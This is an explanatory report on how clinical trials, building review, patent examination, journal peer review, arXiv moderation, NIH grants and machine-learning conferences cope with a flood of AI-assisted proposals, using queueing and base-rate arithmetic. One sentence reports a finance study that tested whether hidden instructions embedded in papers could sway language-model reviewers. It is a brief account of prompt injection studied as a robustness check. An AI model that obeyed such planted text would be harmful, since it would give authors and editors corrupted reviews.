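# Can clinical trials, peer review, patent offices and building departments keep up with AI-generated proposals?

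## How a validation pipeline works and how volume can weaken it

A validation pipeline is an institution, outside the proposer's control, that tests a proposal before other people rely on it. A proposal is anything submitted for checking, such as a scientific paper, a mathematical proof, a candidate drug, a predicted material, a patent application or a set of building plans. Drugs go through clinical trials and a regulator's review of the results. Journals check papers through peer review, patent offices examine applications, and building departments review plans before they issue a permit.

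These institutions developed when a proposal took skilled people weeks or years to prepare, and their staffing reflects the number of proposals people could produce at that pace. AI has since made many kinds of proposal easy to produce. Under the extra volume, a pipeline can fail by delaying proposals too long or by letting too many bad ones through, and fixing the delays may not reduce the errors.

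### What a pass certifies

Drug approval has the strictest requirements. A company must test a drug before selling it in the United States. *The Drug Development Process*, a guide from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists the steps in order: laboratory and animal tests, tests on people, and a decision by FDA staff who have reviewed all the data. The staff look for evidence that the drug works and, according to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, that its health benefits outweigh its known risks.

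Building departments check plans against a written code. Many American jurisdictions base theirs on the International Building Code, a model text from the International Code Council (ICC). The ICC's *Effective Use of the International Building Code* describes it as a set of minimum requirements for public health, safety and welfare. Under the 2024 edition, the building official decides whether plans comply and may interpret the code but not waive its specific requirements. The ICC's commentary on the 2009 edition acknowledges that even a detailed code leaves some room for judgement. A permit therefore means that an official found that the plans met the minimum requirements.

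Peer review gives a weaker guarantee, since acceptance means that a few informed people found the paper credible. The reviewers are volunteers who work on the same topic, and according to UW News, the University of Washington's news service, their job is to check that the science is sound and that the authors have missed nothing critical in the analysis. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, separates three things that reviewers judge: whether a result is new, whether it matters, and whether the evidence supports it. A specialist can often form a first view of novelty and importance from the abstract and a figure. Judging validity takes much longer, because the reviewer has to trace the argument through its data, methods and assumptions, some of which the author never wrote down. Reviewers seldom repeat the experiments.

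A patent does not certify an invention's general safety. To grant one, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) requires that the invention work, that it be new and not obvious, and that the application clearly describe how to make and use it. The patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling the invention, but it does not give the owner permission to make or sell it. Under USPTO's *Guidelines for Examination of Applications for Compliance with the Utility Requirement*, examiners may not ask for evidence that a treatment is safe in humans or for proof of how well it works, so a company can hold a valid patent on a compound that nobody has ever given to a patient. The guidelines leave those questions to other agencies because Congress gave them that job.

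Strictly speaking, only drug approval and building review are safety backstops, because their stated purpose is to keep dangerous things away from the public. A bad paper or patent mostly does harm indirectly, through wasted money and later work that builds on it.

### Queues

The throughput of a pipeline is the number of proposals it can check to its usual standard in a given time, and its backlog is the pile it has received but not yet checked. The simplest model in queueing theory relates the two. It has a single checker, proposals that arrive at random moments, and checks whose length also varies at random. If the checker can finish μ proposals a week on average and λ arrive, then the mean time a proposal spends in the system, including the check itself, is

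1 / (μ − λ) weeks, as long as λ is smaller than μ.

If a pipeline can process 100 proposals a week, the mean time is 0.05 weeks, or about eight hours, when 80 arrive each week. It rises to 0.2 weeks with 95 arrivals and a full week with 99. An increase in arrivals of less than a quarter, from 80 to 99, therefore makes the delay twenty times as long. At 100 or more arrivals the formula no longer applies, because the queue grows without limit. With 120 arrivals a week, the backlog grows by about 20 proposals a week and passes 1,000 within a year.

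Delays climb steeply near the limit because the workload varies randomly. Checkers cannot save idle hours from a quiet day for a busy one, so a busy spell leaves a backlog that only spare capacity can clear, and at 99 arrivals there is hardly any. Raising capacity from 100 to 105 while arrivals stay at 99 cuts the mean time from a week to a sixth of a week. If delay is the only problem, adding a few reviewers can work very well.

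Real pipelines have many checkers working in parallel, which changes the figures but not the steep climb. They can also face much larger increases than those in the example. Jessica (2026) reports in the blog post *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* that the machine-learning journal TMLR went from receiving 500 submissions about every 60 days to receiving 500 every 19. That is a threefold rise, and a journal that relies on volunteers is unlikely to have three times as many reviewers available.

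### Errors

A pipeline can also fail without a queue. Suppose 1,000 proposals arrive and 10 percent of them are sound. The share that is sound before review is the base rate. Reviewers pass 90 percent of the sound proposals and 5 percent of the unsound ones. An unsound proposal that passes is a false positive. Now suppose 9,000 more proposals arrive that took little effort to make. Only 1 percent of these are sound, and the reviewers' pass rates for sound and unsound proposals stay the same.

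| | First 1,000 | 9,000 more | All 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals submitted | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| Unsound proposals submitted | 900 | 8,910 | 9,810 |
| Sound proposals that pass | 90 | 81 | 171 |
| Unsound proposals that pass | 45 | about 445 | about 490 |
| Sound share of all passes | 67% | 15% | 26% |

Before the number of proposals rose to 10,000, 135 passed, and two-thirds of those were sound. Afterwards, about 660 pass, and nearly three-quarters of those are unsound. Adding reviewers alone would not have prevented this, since the example already assumes enough of them to check all 10,000 proposals fully at the old standard. To bring the sound share back to 67 percent, reviewers would have to become more accurate, lowering the false-positive rate from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent.

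With the extra proposals, the number of sound ones that pass rises from 90 to 171. Higher volume alone does not lower the share of passing proposals that are sound. If 10 percent of the 9,000 new proposals had been sound, as in the first batch, that share would have stayed at two thirds, although the number of unsound proposals that passed would have reached 450. Whether the share or the number matters more depends on the pipeline. Journal readers care mostly about the share, because it determines how far they can trust what they read. For a drug regulator or a building department, the number of unsound proposals that pass is more worrying, because each one is a separate hazard.

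The example depends on the assumption that proposals made with little effort are worse on average. One reason to expect this, according to Ma, is that a plausible paper used to take months of expert labour, which kept out many people who had nothing to report. AI removes that hurdle, while checking takes about as much work as before. Selection can also lower quality through the winner's curse, in which the top scorer among very many candidates tends to be worse than its score suggests.

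Bergstrom and Gross (2025) argue in *Will anyone review this paper?* that accurate reviewing also deters weak submissions, because authors use their private sense of how good their work is to decide where to submit. In the model, an author incurs a cost *c* by submitting to an elite journal and gains a reward *v* if the paper is published, so submitting makes sense only if the chance of acceptance is at least *c*/*v*. If the reward is five times the cost, authors who rate their chances below 20 percent don't submit. If the cost is halved, that threshold falls to 10 percent.

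Rising submissions weaken that self-screening because editors must give their best reviewers more work or turn to less accurate ones. Decisions become less reliable, so weak papers are more likely to be accepted and more authors submit them, which adds to the load. Bergstrom and Gross think self-screening could in principle collapse completely, with every author submitting every paper to the top journal, but they consider this unlikely.

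Liu and Tan (2026), in *AI-Assisted Reviewing is Necessary for Avoiding the Review Death Spiral*, extend the model and reach a gloomier conclusion. They assume that review gets noisier once submissions exceed reviewer capacity, and find that the system can suddenly shift to a worse state. In one scenario, the cost of submitting falls from 0.20 to 0.08, while reviewer capacity rises slightly and review becomes slightly noisier. The share of authors who submit then jumps from 53 percent to almost all of them, and the mean quality of accepted papers falls from 0.447 to 0.346 on a scale from 0 to 1. After this shift, roughly halving the underlying noise in each review restores the system, but even doubling reviewer capacity does not.

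The tipping point is uncertain because Liu and Tan chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism and did not measure them. The cost in the original model is also that of submitting a finished manuscript, including the lost chance to publish it immediately in a less selective venue, which a writing tool does little to reduce. Even in the collapsed state, reviewers still pick better than chance. They accept papers averaging 0.346, while the average paper scores about 0.29 under the quality distribution that Liu and Tan assume. The claim about extra reviewers is better supported, because base-rate arithmetic gives the same result without assumptions about how authors behave.

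### Ways to respond

People who run an overloaded pipeline have several options and usually end up using a mixture. *The Price of Submission* (2026) lists five for journals: charging submission fees, making submission take more time, having editors do a quick first sort, paying referees for their reports, and investing in better means of verification. It does not list checking each proposal less carefully, which can happen without anyone deciding to do it.

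Letting the queue lengthen is the easiest choice to defend because it keeps the standard intact. Some proposers will also decide that a weak proposal is not worth a year's wait, though the delay hurts urgent strong proposals as well. Less thorough checks keep reviews on schedule but make them less accurate. If haste raised the false-positive rate for the 10,000 proposals above from 5 to 10 percent, the share of passing proposals that are sound would fall from 26 to 15 percent.

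Triage is a quick first sort that decides which proposals get the full check. Suppose editors skim the same 10,000 proposals and throw out 80 percent of the unsound ones, along with 10 percent of the sound ones. Reviewers now face about 2,130 proposals. If the skim and the full review make unrelated mistakes, 154 sound and 98 unsound proposals pass, and the sound share of passes recovers to 61 percent. But the same things, such as fluent prose, may fool both editors and reviewers. In the worst case, all 490 unsound proposals that would pass full review also survive the skim. Triage then still saves reviewers a great deal of time, but the sound share is 24 percent, slightly lower than without it.

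Caps and fees limit the number of submissions. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) gives two examples from business journals. *The Accounting Review* now limits each author to eight first-round submissions in any 24 months. *California Management Review* began charging submission fees on 1 September 2026, after finding that its existing caps were not enough. A cap also makes authors choose among their own papers, and they seem to choose well. At the International Conference on Machine Learning, authors' rankings of their own submissions predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did. *The Price of Submission* points out that a fee controls the number of submissions but does not ensure that anyone reads them carefully.

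Automated checking could in principle reduce both delay and error, since a program can sort proposals quickly and may catch things that a tired reviewer misses. The early evidence supports a limited role for it. *The Price of Submission* describes one study in which language models distinguished stronger economics papers from weaker ones, but gave different scores when they could see authors' names and affiliations. In a second study, in finance, models also usefully separated stronger papers from weaker ones, and their scores hardly changed with affiliation or with hidden instructions in the text meant to sway them. The finance study still supported using expert judgement, partly because the models scored the best papers too cautiously.

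### The default rule

Every pipeline also has a default rule that determines whether a proposal waits or goes ahead if the checker does not act in time. Overload therefore causes delays where proposals must wait, but it creates danger where they can go ahead without approval.

In the single-checker queue, the share of proposals that go ahead unchecked can rise abruptly as arrivals approach capacity. Suppose capacity is still 100 a week and any proposal not checked within a week goes ahead. At 80 arrivals a week, practically none reach the deadline. At 95, about 0.7 percent do. At 99, 37 percent do, or somewhat less in practice, because each proposal that goes ahead leaves the queue and makes room for the next. At 120, at least one proposal in six must go through unchecked, however the office arranges its work. An office that had met its deadline for years could let a large share of proposals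 through unchecked after a modest rise in applications.

A single agency can work under both kinds of rule. Nobody may sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, but a first study in humans may begin if the agency does not put it on hold within thirty days, according to the law firm Daeryun Law.

A burden of proof can have a similar effect even without a deadline. American patent examiners must make a case against an application before the applicant has to defend it. When they assess whether an invention is useful, the USPTO tells them to treat the applicant's factual statements as true unless they have evidence that would give an expert reason to doubt them. An examiner who runs out of time to look for that evidence has little basis for refusing the application.

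A rule that holds proposals for review protects the public only if people don't use them before the review is finished. But scientists can read and cite a manuscript before any referee has seen it, and a company may be free to use an AI system's output without anyone's approval.

### Whether checking stays scarce

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking becomes the scarce step as production gets cheaper. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and experience. As the gap widens, AI systems can do more work that people cannot afford to check, and the value of the output is limited by how much of it people can verify. They point out that the first products to sell widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, which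 users can judge in seconds. They also expect the supply of checkers to shrink, because junior staff learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that AI now takes over. And they expect firms under competitive pressure to find it profitable to deploy unverified work.

Most of this is theory, and the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that verification depends on human time. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, gets a related result for peer review, where making papers easier to produce can reduce the amount of verified knowledge even if editors make the best possible decisions.

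Liu and Tan make the opposing claim that AI will also reduce the work of checking. They start from the same shortage, but argue that because the number of human reviewers cannot grow fast enough, any gain in precision will have to come from AI assistance. Tan's laboratory has built an open-source reviewing tool, OpenAIReview, which the UChicago Data Science Institute presents as a way to give any researcher good feedback on a paper at low cost.

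Catalini and colleagues reply that AI checking AI produces false confidence, because the two are likely to share blind spots. As with triage, a second check adds little if both checks miss the same bad proposals. How much the blind spots overlap has to be measured, and it could differ depending on whether the reviewer is the model that produced the output or one that another company trained on different data.

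Ma also argues that even if the best systems become reliable, paper mills and careless authors can keep using worse ones as long as journals and employers reward work that merely looks plausible. Ma adds that a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, while a better checker still has to work through them one at a time. This second point seems weaker than the first, because a journal can run a program on every submission and charge the author for it, so checking papers one at a time need not be slow or expensive. Ma's evidence that automated checkers miss too many serious errors is also limited to current tools, which may improve quickly.

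Ma proposes shifting some of the work back to the author, who would supply a map of the paper's claims, evidence and assumptions so that a human or machine reviewer could test the links separately. The idea comes from formal mathematics, where collaborators split a long proof into small pieces and a computer checks each one.

The disagreement is partly about what a check consists of. Much of peer review and patent examination is reading and reasoning, and software may take over a growing share of that work, though it is unclear whether its errors are independent enough for its checks to be useful. A clinical trial is different because the evidence does not exist until patients have taken the drug and time has passed. AI can help choose the drug, design the trial and write up the results, but it cannot shorten a required two-year follow-up.

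## Journals and the arXiv preprint server

Scientific papers are among the easiest proposals to count, because arXiv, the world's largest preprint server, publishes its monthly totals. arXiv is a free website where researchers post papers in physics, mathematics, computer science and several other fields. A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before a journal has reviewed it, and some preprints never go to a journal.

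arXiv moderates submissions but does not peer review them. Its moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in their subjects, and Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, puts their number at about 300. They check that a paper is in the right category, meets basic scholarly standards and contains original research that people in the field might want to read. They can turn away plagiarism or badly misrepresented data if they notice it, but they do not referee the results or give authors feedback. Their work is a form of triage, except that no full check has to follow.

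### The rise in submissions

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's own counts for three Septembers. The table also includes Cutts's figure for November 2022, an average calculated from the annual total that Achim cites, and the October 2026 count from *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
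|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| November 2022 | 17,271 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| Average month in 2025 | about 23,700 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 | 42,152 |

Submissions took eight years to double, growing by about 10 percent a year, and then nearly doubled again in two years, growing by 40 percent a year. They kept growing at roughly the old rate for almost two years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the annual total rose by only 14 percent in 2025. Most of the near-doubling came in 2026, when September submissions were 70 percent above the 2025 monthly average.

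Chatbots had been able to polish prose for three years by then, which suggests that help with writing was not the main cause. Newer tools do more of the research itself. Gault (2026) describes scientists using language models to work through large data sets, write code and design parts of experiments, as well as to write papers. The growth is also uneven, with submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category rising more than sixfold in two years while other categories doubled (Avasthi, 2026).

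Moderators' workload has grown with the number of submissions. September's submissions, split equally among 300 people, would come to about 135 each, compared with 58 in November 2022. The September papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five submissions.

Journals report smaller increases. Achim cites Elsevier's count of 3.5 million submissions in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025, a rise of about 20 percent. Springer Nature's submissions grew by more than 30 percent, to 3.1 million. Both increases are well above the growth in published papers over much of the twentieth century, which was about 4 to 6 percent a year. Submission counts overstate the number of new papers, though, because a manuscript that two journals reject and a third accepts counts as three submissions.

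Editors also find it harder to recruit reviewers. Achim cites eight years of data from a major submission system, in which reviewers accepted 43 percent of invitations in 2018 and 22 percent in 2024. An editor who wanted two reviewers therefore had to invite about nine people in 2024, up from about five in 2018.

The share of invitations that reviewers accepted fell from 43 to 22 percent, but the number of invitations more than doubled over the same period, so reviewers agreed to at least as many reviews as before. They refused many more because editors sent many more invitations. The decline in the share also began long before language models. At six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from 56 percent in 2003 to 37 percent in 2015. The figures suggest that the supply of reviews has not kept up with demand, and AI has added to a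 shortage that already existed.

### arXiv's new rules

arXiv has tightened its rules four times in a year. In October 2025 it dealt with computer science papers that contain no new results, which a language model can write quickly. These are mainly review articles, which summarise other people's research, and position papers, which argue for a view. Authors must now get such a paper through peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will post it, The Decoder reported. Formally, the rule was not new. arXiv had never listed either type among the content it accepts, but moderators had let papers of both types in at their discretion. Ordinary research papers were unaffected, although arXiv said it might extend the measure to other fields. The rule saves moderators' time by passing the work to journals and conferences, which are short of reviewers themselves.

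In January 2026, according to Gault, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from someone who already posts there, whereas an academic email address had been enough before.

In May arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. Evidence of a violation includes references to papers that do not exist or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The ban also punishes carelessness more than bad research, because an author who deletes the fake references can submit an equally worthless paper without breaking the rule.

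The fourth change, on 1 October 2026, limited how much anyone can submit. Each person may make at most two new submissions per calendar month, across all subjects, and have at most three active at once. theHigherGeometer (2026) notes that the cap on active submissions dates from 2024. A submission counts only toward the limit of the person who submits it, not those of the co-authors. A paper that moderators reject still counts, because they had to read it, but a paper that the author withdraws before arXiv announces it does not. Revised versions of posted papers do not count toward the monthly limit.

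Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators dealt individually with the few people who went well beyond it. AI has removed that limit. The cap is meant as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. In a statement that Gault quotes, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Good papers can then wait days or weeks.

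### Objections to the limit

Avasthi uses Dietterich's account to argue against the cap. If a small group causes the trouble, arXiv should act against that group rather than limit every submitter in every field. The cap may also fail to stop paper mills, which are businesses that produce papers for sale. arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate who submits, and a paper mill can rotate its submitters in the same way. telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the cap like this too.

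This loophole could cancel the limit's effect. Suppose that in one month 950 people submit one paper each and 50 people submit six each, for a total of 1,250. A limit of two papers per person cuts the total by 16 percent, to 1,050. If each of those 50 people then finds two co-authors to submit the other four papers, the total returns to 1,250. The endorsement rule makes it harder to invent new submitters, but it doesn't restrict people who already have accounts.

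A limit of two papers a month allows 24 a year, so it hardly restricts honest authors who work steadily. It does affect those who want to post several papers at once. Avasthi's examples include a laboratory that finishes three papers together after two years of work and a student who wants to post several thesis chapters. The laboratory can ask a co-author to submit the third paper, but the student may be the sole author and have to wait. A few weeks' delay is usually a minor problem, but it could matter before a conference deadline or when two groups are racing to publish the same result.

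Avasthi's broader complaint is that the cap discourages people from sharing small pieces of work. Preprint servers let authors decide what is worth showing, including a failed experiment or a minor improvement to a method. An author who has two slots a month, and loses one whenever a moderator rejects a paper, has a reason to hold such work back. Avasthi would prefer arXiv to check papers with software and process them faster when authors attach their data, code and a record of how they did the work. Honest researchers already have these materials, and faking them convincingly for many papers would take a lot of work.

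That plan deserves a trial, but the software would have to be good enough to replace some human reading, and arXiv needed to reduce the load before it had such software. A uniform cap is practical because moderators, whose time is already short, don't have to identify which authors abuse the system. Cutts is more sympathetic to slowing down for its own sake, because more papers don't necessarily mean more progress.

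In October 2026, the first month of the limit, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, 4.4 percent more than in September. Submissions had been growing by 3 to 4 percent a month since mid-2025, so October's total is about what might have been expected without the limit. But one month is a short trial, and monthly totals also vary for ordinary reasons such as conference deadlines. The total includes submissions that moderators later rejected, and it doesn't show whether the heaviest submitters sent fewer papers while others sent more.

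### Are the extra papers worse?

arXiv thinks many of the additional submissions are not as good as the old ones. Its announcement describes more thin papers of narrow scope, more authors splitting one study into several articles, and more dense papers written by AI. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, told Marketplace in *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI puts "a kind of sheen" on articles whose argument is weak. These are the impressions of people who read many submissions, but neither source gives numbers to support them.

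*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang, Ginsparg and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints and 28,000 peer review reports. It estimated when each scientist began using a language model from the wording of their abstracts, then compared their later output with that of similar scientists who had not started. Adopters produced between 23.7 and 89.3 percent more papers, depending on their field and background. Some of the largest increases were among researchers at Asian institutions, many of whom write in English as a second language. For them, a language model may remove an obstacle that had little to do with the quality of their science.

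The comparison is observational, and researchers with several results ready to write up have more reason to try a writing tool and would have published more anyway. The detector can also mistake a change in style for AI use. The increases in the study are also too small to fully explain the recent surge. Even if every arXiv author had started using a language model after September 2024 and had gained the largest increase in the study, submissions would have risen by 89 percent by September 2026, but they rose by 96 percent. Since many authors had started earlier, more capable tools or new authors must account for much of the growth.

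Kusumegi and colleagues also looked at whether complex writing was still a sign of good work. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of later publication among papers written without a language model, but a lower chance among papers written with one. An editor who had learned to trust a sophisticated style would now be misled by it in a large share of submissions.

Later publication is an imperfect measure of quality, because reviewers may mark down a paper that sounds like a chatbot even if the science is good. The result shows that polished writing has lost much of its value as a clue to quality, but it doesn't establish how many of the new papers are sound.

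Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, examined one kind of mass-produced paper, which uses data from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a large American survey whose data anyone can download. Each paper tests whether one possible cause, such as the level of a vitamin in the blood, is associated with one illness. With hundreds of variables for causes and hundreds for illnesses, many thousands of such papers are possible, and a short program can run the analysis for each.

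Suchak and colleagues found 341 papers of this type. Journals published an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in 2024 up to early October. Some of the papers used only certain survey years or age groups without giving a reason, which makes it easier to try different subsets of the data until one gives a positive result.

A standard test gives a false alarm about one time in 20 when there is no real association. Someone who tests 20 unrelated pairs therefore has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one that looks significant. Each paper reports only one pair, so its reviewers cannot see the other 19. Suchak and colleagues corrected for the number of tests across 28 of the papers, all about depression, and only 13 of the 28 associations remained statistically significant. The other 15 may still be real, but the evidence for them is much weaker than the papers suggested.

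These papers are better evidence that peer review is failing than a rise in submissions would be, because they all passed it. The link to AI is less certain. Suchak and colleagues suspected paper mills and AI-assisted writing, and the timing fits, but they could not tell how any particular paper was written. Someone with a template and a statistics package could produce such papers by hand, though more slowly.

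### When effort stops being a signal

Achim's model suggests how making papers easier to write could harm peer review even if the number of authors stayed the same. It includes researchers, an editor and volunteer reviewers. Each researcher knows how promising their project is, but the editor can see only the paper's scope, meaning roughly how ambitious and extensive it is. A wider scope makes the paper potentially more valuable, but it also takes the researcher more work and gives reviewers more to check.

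The editor announces how deeply reviewers will examine papers of each scope, and researchers then choose what to submit. Researchers want the review to confirm as large a contribution as possible, but they weigh this against the effort of producing the paper. The editor wants reviewers to confirm as much knowledge as possible in their limited time.

Suppose there are two researchers, one with a weak project and one with a strong project, and the editor has designed a different option for each. The weak researcher will stay with the modest option only if

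extra confirmed value from choosing the ambitious option ≤ extra cost of producing it.

When research is expensive, this condition is easy to meet. Suppose a paper of scope *x* costs *k* × *x*² to produce, where a modest paper has a scope of 1 and an ambitious one a scope of 2. Suppose also that the weak researcher would gain 1 unit of value by imitating the strong one. If *k* is 1, imitation costs an extra 3 units, so it isn't worthwhile, and the editor can tell from a paper's scope which researcher sent it. If AI reduces *k* to 0.1, imitation costs only an extra 0.3 units, and the weak researcher submits the ambitious paper too.

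The editor could restore the difference by asking for a larger scope. At *k* = 0.1, the ambitious option would need a scope of about 3.3 to deter the weak researcher, giving reviewers about two-thirds more to read than at a scope of 2. At *k* = 0.01, it would need a scope of about 10. Achim proves more generally that maintaining the original gap between the rewards for strong and weak work eventually requires more reviewing time than any fixed budget allows.

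The editor can also discourage weak researchers from imitating strong ones by giving strong papers less scrutiny than would be most productive and weak papers more. This works because researchers in the model value scrutiny, which can confirm their results. But it shifts reviewing time to papers where that time is likely to confirm less. Once papers are easy enough to produce, making them even easier can only reduce the amount of knowledge that a given amount of reviewing time confirms, or leave it unchanged.

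Reviewers then add to the loss by offering fewer hours as the average hour of reviewing achieves less. In one version of the model, this multiplies the loss from misdirected scrutiny by 2 / (2 − ε), where ε is the percentage gain in confirmed knowledge from one percent more reviewing time. If ε is 0.5, the loss is a third larger. An editor may eventually stop trying to tell the two groups apart and treat all papers alike. After that, making papers easier to write does no further damage.

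The problem in the model comes entirely from the editor's inability to observe quality directly. If the editor could observe it, weak researchers would gain nothing by imitating strong ones, and making papers easier to produce would increase, or at least not reduce, both confirmed knowledge and reviewing time.

Some of the model's assumptions are open to doubt. It assumes that AI makes research easier but doesn't change how long a review takes. Achim separately finds that better checking tools help, so the actual outcome depends on how quickly checking improves compared with writing. In Achim's worked example, a bad idea never passes review and more scrutiny only improves the chance of confirming a good one, so the damage consists of good results that nobody confirms. The depression papers point to a different problem, that weak results pass, and their authors would presumably have preferred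 less scrutiny.

The evidence for the individual steps is also mixed. The reversal that Kusumegi and colleagues found supports the idea that visible signs of effort have become less informative, although they measured elaborate writing, whereas Achim's signal is scope. The claim that reviewers are withdrawing has less support, since they have been agreeing to about as many reviews as before. Achim does not estimate how easy research must become before the decline begins, so it is unclear whether journals have reached that point.

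Bergstrom and Gross (*PLOS Biology*, 2026) describe a feedback loop between overload and inaccurate review that begins with a rise in submissions. The decline Achim describes can occur without any such rise, and a journal could suffer from both problems at once.

The two accounts have different implications for a cap on submissions. If overload is the main problem, a cap should make review more accurate and deter weak authors again. In Achim's model, fewer papers would leave more reviewing time for each one, but the editor would still not know which of them deserved it. A cap could help the editor only by making authors hold back their weaker papers, and it gives an author with just one paper no reason to hold it back.

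Achim mostly proposes ways to replace the missing information or save reviewers' time. Software that checks calculations and code would leave experts more time to judge whether a result is new and important. Better screening by editors would help if it picked up something about quality that a paper's scope does not reveal. A fee could also replace the effort that writing a paper no longer requires, but it would have to rise with the paper's scope. The extra charge for an ambitious paper must be more than a weak researcher would gain by submitting it instead of a modest one, and less than a strong researcher would gain. A flat fee adds the same amount to both kinds of paper, so it can deter some people from submitting but cannot separate weak from strong researchers among those who still submit. Most journals that charge use a flat fee. Achim cites a census of 500 economics journals in which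 22.6 percent charged for submission, with a median fee of $143.

The most radical remedy is to let authors pay for the reviewing time they use. In the model, this removes the problem of hidden quality because authors bear the full cost of the scrutiny they ask for. Achim acknowledges that it would be hard to arrange. Paying reviewers by the hour or by the report doesn't reward them for being careful, and a journal would need some way to check the quality of their reviews.

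### Rationing grant applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, has also tried rationing applications. Its July 2025 notice, *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*, limited each principal investigator (the scientist who leads a project) to six applications per calendar year, starting that September. The NIH said that AI tools made it possible to produce applications in bulk, and that some investigators had submitted more than 40 in a single round. It also said it would not consider applications that AI had substantially written.

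The NIH rule is harder to evade than arXiv's, which a group can get around with little effort by naming a different submitter. An NIH application led by several investigators counts against each of them, so a team cannot submit more applications by taking turns. A group can still name a more junior colleague as the leader, but that person would then be responsible for the money and the work.

However, the NIH acknowledged that few investigators submit more than six applications a year. The cap can stop someone from sending 40, but it can do little if thousands of people go from two applications to four. Similarly, a person who used to post one paper a year on arXiv can now post 24 without breaking the rule. Caps work best when a few people cause most of the load. Dietterich's description suggests that a few people take up most of the moderators' time at arXiv, but the record total in October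 suggests that they may not account for most submissions.

The number of applications to the NIH also depends on its budget and on how many scientists are short of money, so a change after September 2025 would not by itself show the cap's effect. A better test would compare investigators who used to exceed the limit with similar investigators who stayed just below it, and check whether the first group's remaining applications scored higher. If they did, the cap would have made people choose their best ideas, but if the scores stayed the same, it would only have reduced the number of applications.

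The NIH cap can hurt an honest applicant more than arXiv's does. A researcher who misses a slot on arXiv waits until the next month, but one who has used six NIH applications may have to wait until the next year, and resubmitting a rejected application after revision counts toward the six. If each application independently has a 20 percent chance of success, six give a 74 percent chance of at least one grant. At a 10 percent success rate, that chance drops to 47 percent, and it would take 12 applications to raise it to 72 percent. The limit is hardest on people who depend on grants for their salaries, and it becomes harder as grant money gets scarcer.

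### Who bears the cost

A cap mainly affects people who produce a lot, honestly or not. It is easier to justify when they can choose which papers to submit and the delay is short. arXiv's limit meets this standard fairly well, because co-authors can share the submitting and a slot returns every month. It is harder on people who work alone and on anyone who loses a slot through a moderator's mistake.

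A fee of $143 is trivial to a well-funded laboratory, but it could be a large part of a monthly salary for a researcher in a poor country. It may therefore deter poor authors with good papers but not rich authors with weak ones, and paper mills can pass the fee on to their customers. Journals can waive the fee for authors who cannot afford it, but then they need a way to stop others from claiming the waiver.

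Many of the researchers who gained most from language models in the study by Kusumegi and colleagues write in a second language, and some also have little funding. A submission fee could offset part of their gain. A cap on the number of papers would do them less harm, since a researcher who goes from one paper a year to two would still be far below the limit. If a journal has to ration submissions, a generous cap that counts each paper against every author seems fairer than a flat fee and harder to evade than arXiv's present rule. Large numbers of people could still submit one or two weak papers each, which someone would have to read.

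## Machine-learning conferences and AI-written reviews

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. Volunteers review the papers much as they would for a journal, but they have to finish by a fixed date because the conference has a venue and an opening day. Organisers who receive too many papers can't take longer, as a journal could, so they must recruit more reviewers, give each one more papers or accept thinner reviews. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2026) set a 28 July deadline for papers for its 2027 conference and promised final decisions on 30 November, however many papers arrived.

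Some of the overload still turns into a queue at later conferences. The 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) rejected 8,408 papers and authors withdrew another 5,042, according to ICLR (2026). Authors can send these papers to the next conference, where new reviewers review them from the beginning.

### More papers than reviewers

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) compiles submission counts for ICLR, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). The table adds an informal count for ICLR 2027.

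| Year | ICLR | ICML | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,422 | 5,630 | 10,411 |
| 2024 | 7,304 | 9,653 | 15,671 |
| 2025 | 11,672 | 12,107 | 21,575 |
| 2026 | 19,809 | 24,371 | 29,703 (estimate) |
| 2027 | about 60,000 | | |

The NeurIPS estimate for 2026 assumes that the previous year's growth rate continued. The ICLR count for 2027 comes from a social media post by Hiemstra (2026), who shared a tally by the researcher Denny Zhou. If the tally is right, ICLR received more papers this year than the 55,972 it received in its 14 earlier years combined. AI explains only part of the growth. ICLR's program chairs note that much of it came before AI tools could do substantial research, and they attribute that earlier growth to newcomers entering the field faster than it could train experts.

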